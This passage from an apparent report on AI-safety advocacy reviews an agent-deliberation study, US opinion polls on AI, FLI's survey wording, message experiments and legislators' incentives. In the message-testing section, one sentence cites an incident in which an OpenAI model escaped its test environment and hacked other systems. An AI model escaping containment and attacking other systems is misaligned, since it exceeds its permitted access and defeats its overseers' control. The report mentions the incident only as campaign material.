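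Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted. If a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the differences add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80 out of 100. This measure is a version of preference attainment, but here the researchers assigned the agents' behaviour at random, so they could identify causes.

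Agents gained influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Influence also depended on the model. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most and those built on Mistral Large the least. A person could therefore lose out because somebody else had a pushier agent or paid for a better model. The designers could limit message length and give everyone the same model, but whoever runs the system would then decide how forcefully people may argue.

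Agents may also agree too readily. In an earlier test, the researchers had them write policies in ordinary language, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to create some conflict. People would be suspicious of a citizens' panel that reached consensus that fast. One participant in the human study complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

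Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than to replace them. Four-fifths of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people, which they hadn't tried in the study.

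## What surveys and message experiments show about public opinion

A citizens' panel can only change the minds of the people who attend it, but campaigns such as FLI's advertising try to reach millions. If they succeed, opinion surveys should show it. Most of the evidence here comes from Americans, who have become more worried about AI. It is less clear that campaigners caused this, or that the worry is strong enough to change a legislator's vote.

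### Opinion in 2026

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

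A single poll can mislead, because small changes in wording can shift the answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares five surveys that recruited people at random. It excludes polls of volunteers who sign up online to answer surveys, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

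The table shows the five surveys, with additional figures from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

| Pollster, 2026 | What people chose between | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
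| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, June to July | Effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, October | "Extremely bad" or "extremely good" for society | 17% | 2% |

In every survey, more people are negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Many people choose a middle answer when offered one. In Pew's survey, for example, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited.

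Roser also cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. This is a slightly stronger claim than the poll supports, since someone who answers "somewhat concerned" may never have thought about the subject before being polled.

### Did concern rise with the campaigns?

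Pew has asked about concern and excitement every year since 2021. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*:

| Year | All adults | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
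| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In that time, ChatGPT became popular, FLI published its pause letter, and the heads of the leading AI companies warned about extinction. Pew's annual figures can't separate the effects of these events, so they don't show whether the letter changed public opinion.

The later campaigns had no visible effect on the national figure. Concern rose from 50% in the June 2025 survey to 52% in June 2026, a change that could be due to chance. FLI released its superintelligence statement and ran the first four months of its advertising between those surveys. This isn't strong evidence that the advertisements failed, because the five states where the advertising began have about 9% of the country's population. Even a five-point shift there would move the national figure by less than half a point.

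Concern about AI among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The rise had begun by June 2025, before either campaign, and fear of job losses is a more obvious explanation than the campaigns. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years.

Party politics may also have affected public concern about AI. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned in June 2025, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, Republicans were at 49% and Democrats at 56%. Some Democrats may have been reacting to President Trump's enthusiasm for AI rather than to campaigners' messages.

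Other surveys show different trends. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, when the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, much as it had in 2022. A reader could cite Gallup as evidence that FLI's advertising worked or Pew as evidence that it didn't, but neither pollster designed its survey to test a campaign.

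On balance, campaigners seem to have drawn on existing public worry about AI more than they created it. This is least certain for the spring of 2023, when FLI's letter was one of the things people were worrying about.

### FLI's poll of likely voters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has polling evidence that the public supports its position. Its *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February, ten days after the advertising campaign began. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, 80% chose Statement A and 10% chose Statement B. FLI called this "a clear public mandate".

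Statement A described AI that serves people without replacing them, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights, and companies held accountable for harm. Statement B described fast progress without heavy rules, where safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works.

Asking people to choose between two statements is a respectable method, partly because it avoids the known problem that some people agree with almost any statement. If 15% of respondents do so and the rest split 55 to 45 on some question, a pollster who asks only whether people agree with the more popular view will find 15 + (0.85 × 55) = 62% agreement. A pollster who asks only about the opposite view will find 15 + (0.85 × 45) = 53%, so both views will appear to have majority support.

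Statement A in FLI's main pair combines at least six popular ideas, so choosing it doesn't show support for all of them. A parent who cares only about chatbots and children would choose it even if she didn't want to limit the size of technology companies. FLI's narrower pairs suggest that this happened. Only 69% chose the statement about preventing AI monopolies, and 72% chose the one about making companies responsible for harm. If everyone who chose Statement A had accepted everything in it, its support should not have been higher than support for its least popular part. Statement A also mentioned no trade-offs, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China.

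FLI used the weaker agree-or-disagree format for its most radical demand. It reports that 69% of respondents agreed and 9% disagreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be developed safely. To disagree, respondents had to reject a condition that sounds like common sense, and many may have been thinking about superintelligence for the first time.

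Pew Research Center asked a much plainer question in the same week. In *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. A Fox News poll, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, surveyed registered voters, who are closer to FLI's sample. Six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said it was moving too slowly.

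These questions differ from FLI's, so wording can't explain the entire gap. But more than a third of voters in the Fox poll were content with the pace of AI or wanted it to go faster, while only a tenth of voters in FLI's poll chose the fast option. FLI is right about which side most voters are on but probably exaggerates the size of the majority. To its credit, it published enough of the wording for outsiders to see why. It also weighted the sample to match the 2024 vote and used questions about fictional politicians to catch respondents who weren't paying attention.

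### What messages do to the people who read them

Researchers can test a message much better than they can test a whole campaign, because they can show the message to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who didn't see it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* to examine the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms.

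Researchers ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that the three sets would differ only in subject.

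The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (out of 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (out of 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
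| Impact if they happened (out of 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these numbers is negative, whereas all of them should be if extinction talk were a distraction. That one was borderline significant after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran, and it changed sign when they repeated the test. People in the third study also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

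This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that frightened readers stop caring about biased algorithms. It doesn't address the version that matters most to Amnesty, which is about institutions. Survey respondents can rate both dangers as serious, but ministers with limited time and foundations with limited money have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiment does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

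Hoes and Gilardi questioned each participant only once, so their study doesn't show whether the effects lasted even a week. In earlier rounds they also asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report whether the headlines affected how many people signed.

Campaigners have been more interested in which message works best. The Seismic Foundation, whose survey work is consistent with FLI's softer advertising, partnered with a think tank and the campaign agency Blue State to test messages on 1,063 people, according to Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. The resulting paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and that messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. A high score in a message test,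 however, doesn't mean that anyone went on to act.

Messages about AI may work better when they end with extinction than when they begin with it. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raising catastrophe. Engagious reports that this order worked with all four groups. But it didn't randomly assign people to different versions, so the order may have mattered less than the firm thinks.

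Some tests of AI safety messages are weaker still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard before and after they heard about the danger of extinction. People who attend such a talk aren't typical of the public, and without a comparison group it's hard to tell whether the talk persuaded them or they were just being polite. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent three minutes learning about AI risk and then reported how much their views had changed.

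### From opinion to action

There is much less evidence on whether messages about AI get people to sign, donate or vote, and some of it is discouraging for campaigners. In a multi-country experiment involving petitions on Change.org, political messages about AI's economic effects moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction. But they made people less likely to take part in political mobilisation and reduced support for the most extreme petitions.

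Experiments on other causes show that people's actions can change quickly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely than a control group to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. In the second study, those who talked with the chatbot were also 6.1 points more likely to give their charity earnings to the organisation behind the petition.

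Their support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect, even though signing rose a great deal. This is useful to an organisation collecting signatures, but it also gives politicians a reason to be wary of petitions, since a signature may mainly show that somebody asked persuasively. FLI also shouldn't expect effects of this size from television advertisements, which don't adapt to each person as these conversations did.

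None of these experiments followed participants until an election. A better test of a campaign would show its real material to a random half of a sample, question everyone again a month later, and record whether they did something that takes effort, such as calling a legislator.

### Knowing about a law and supporting it

German data suggest that knowing about a law has little to do with supporting it, though educational campaigns often assume that learning about a law leads people to support it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

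The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram that links answers that help predict one another. Software searched for the set of links that best fit the data without making the network too complicated. The researchers repeated this search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey and built a single network from the results, to reduce the influence of a few unusual respondents.

Whether people had heard of the EU's rules depended mainly on how interested they were in AI and whether they had looked for information. Support for legal requirements depended on their politics and on whether they thought the existing plans were adequate, too strict or too weak. A newsletter like FLI's might therefore inform its readers without increasing support for legal requirements.

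A survey taken over three days can't establish the causal links that the arrows in such a diagram suggest. The researchers also ruled out some directions of influence in advance, such as views on AI affecting political preference. To find out whether information changes support, researchers would have to randomly assign who receives it.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to weigh aims against each other, which FLI's poll mostly didn't. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Both researchers also worked on the study of the EU's 2020 consultation.

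Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied three features of the proposals: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. This was about four times the effect of either other feature. The 12-point effect can't be compared directly with FLI's 80%, because it doesn't measure the share of people who prefer safety. But it suggests that people have a preference for safety that other considerations can outweigh.

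People in five countries preferred international rules for AI, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. FLI wants an international agency, so its task looks hardest in the two countries whose agreement it most needs. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI, which is more encouraging for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

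People with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most legislators come from this group, so they may underestimate how cautious their voters are. But the proposals were hypothetical, and nobody had to pay for them. The experiment also can't show whether opinions would stay the same after a few months of opposing advertising.

### Why a legislator may not respond

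A large majority can have little political weight if few people in it vote on the issue. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 64,000 think AI is moving too fast and 35,000 disagree. Only 1% of the first group (640 people) would change their vote over AI, but 3% of the second group (1,050 people) would, perhaps because they work in data centres. A legislator who sided with the majority would then lose more votes than they gained.

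Surveys rarely measure directly how AI ranks against people's other concerns, but AI trailed issues such as the cost of living in one poll before the midterms. People who reject warnings about AI also often do so because they have other concerns. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that about 31% disagreed, and that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities mattered more, which was the most common reason.

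People also want several things from AI policy at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Most also gave high importance to economic growth, and about half to technological innovation, so legislators can cite the poll to support or oppose a safety bill.

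Broad agreement tends to shrink when the question becomes specific. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about another 500 in 2023. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. As with surveys of the public, the researchers couldn't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events between the surveys.

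Across both years, 80% of these officials thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, but only 52% said the same about auditing hiring systems for bias, a policy close to Amnesty's concerns. Just 24% favoured a universal basic income as a response to AI. Three-quarters of officials wanted regulation, but that general support is a poor guide to which bills they would support. More than half also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so good briefing material gives an NGO a chance to influence them that a poll doesn't.

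Distrust of government is another obstacle. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who trusted the government more in a 2023 American survey were also more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, though the survey can't show that trust causes this support. In the Fox poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.
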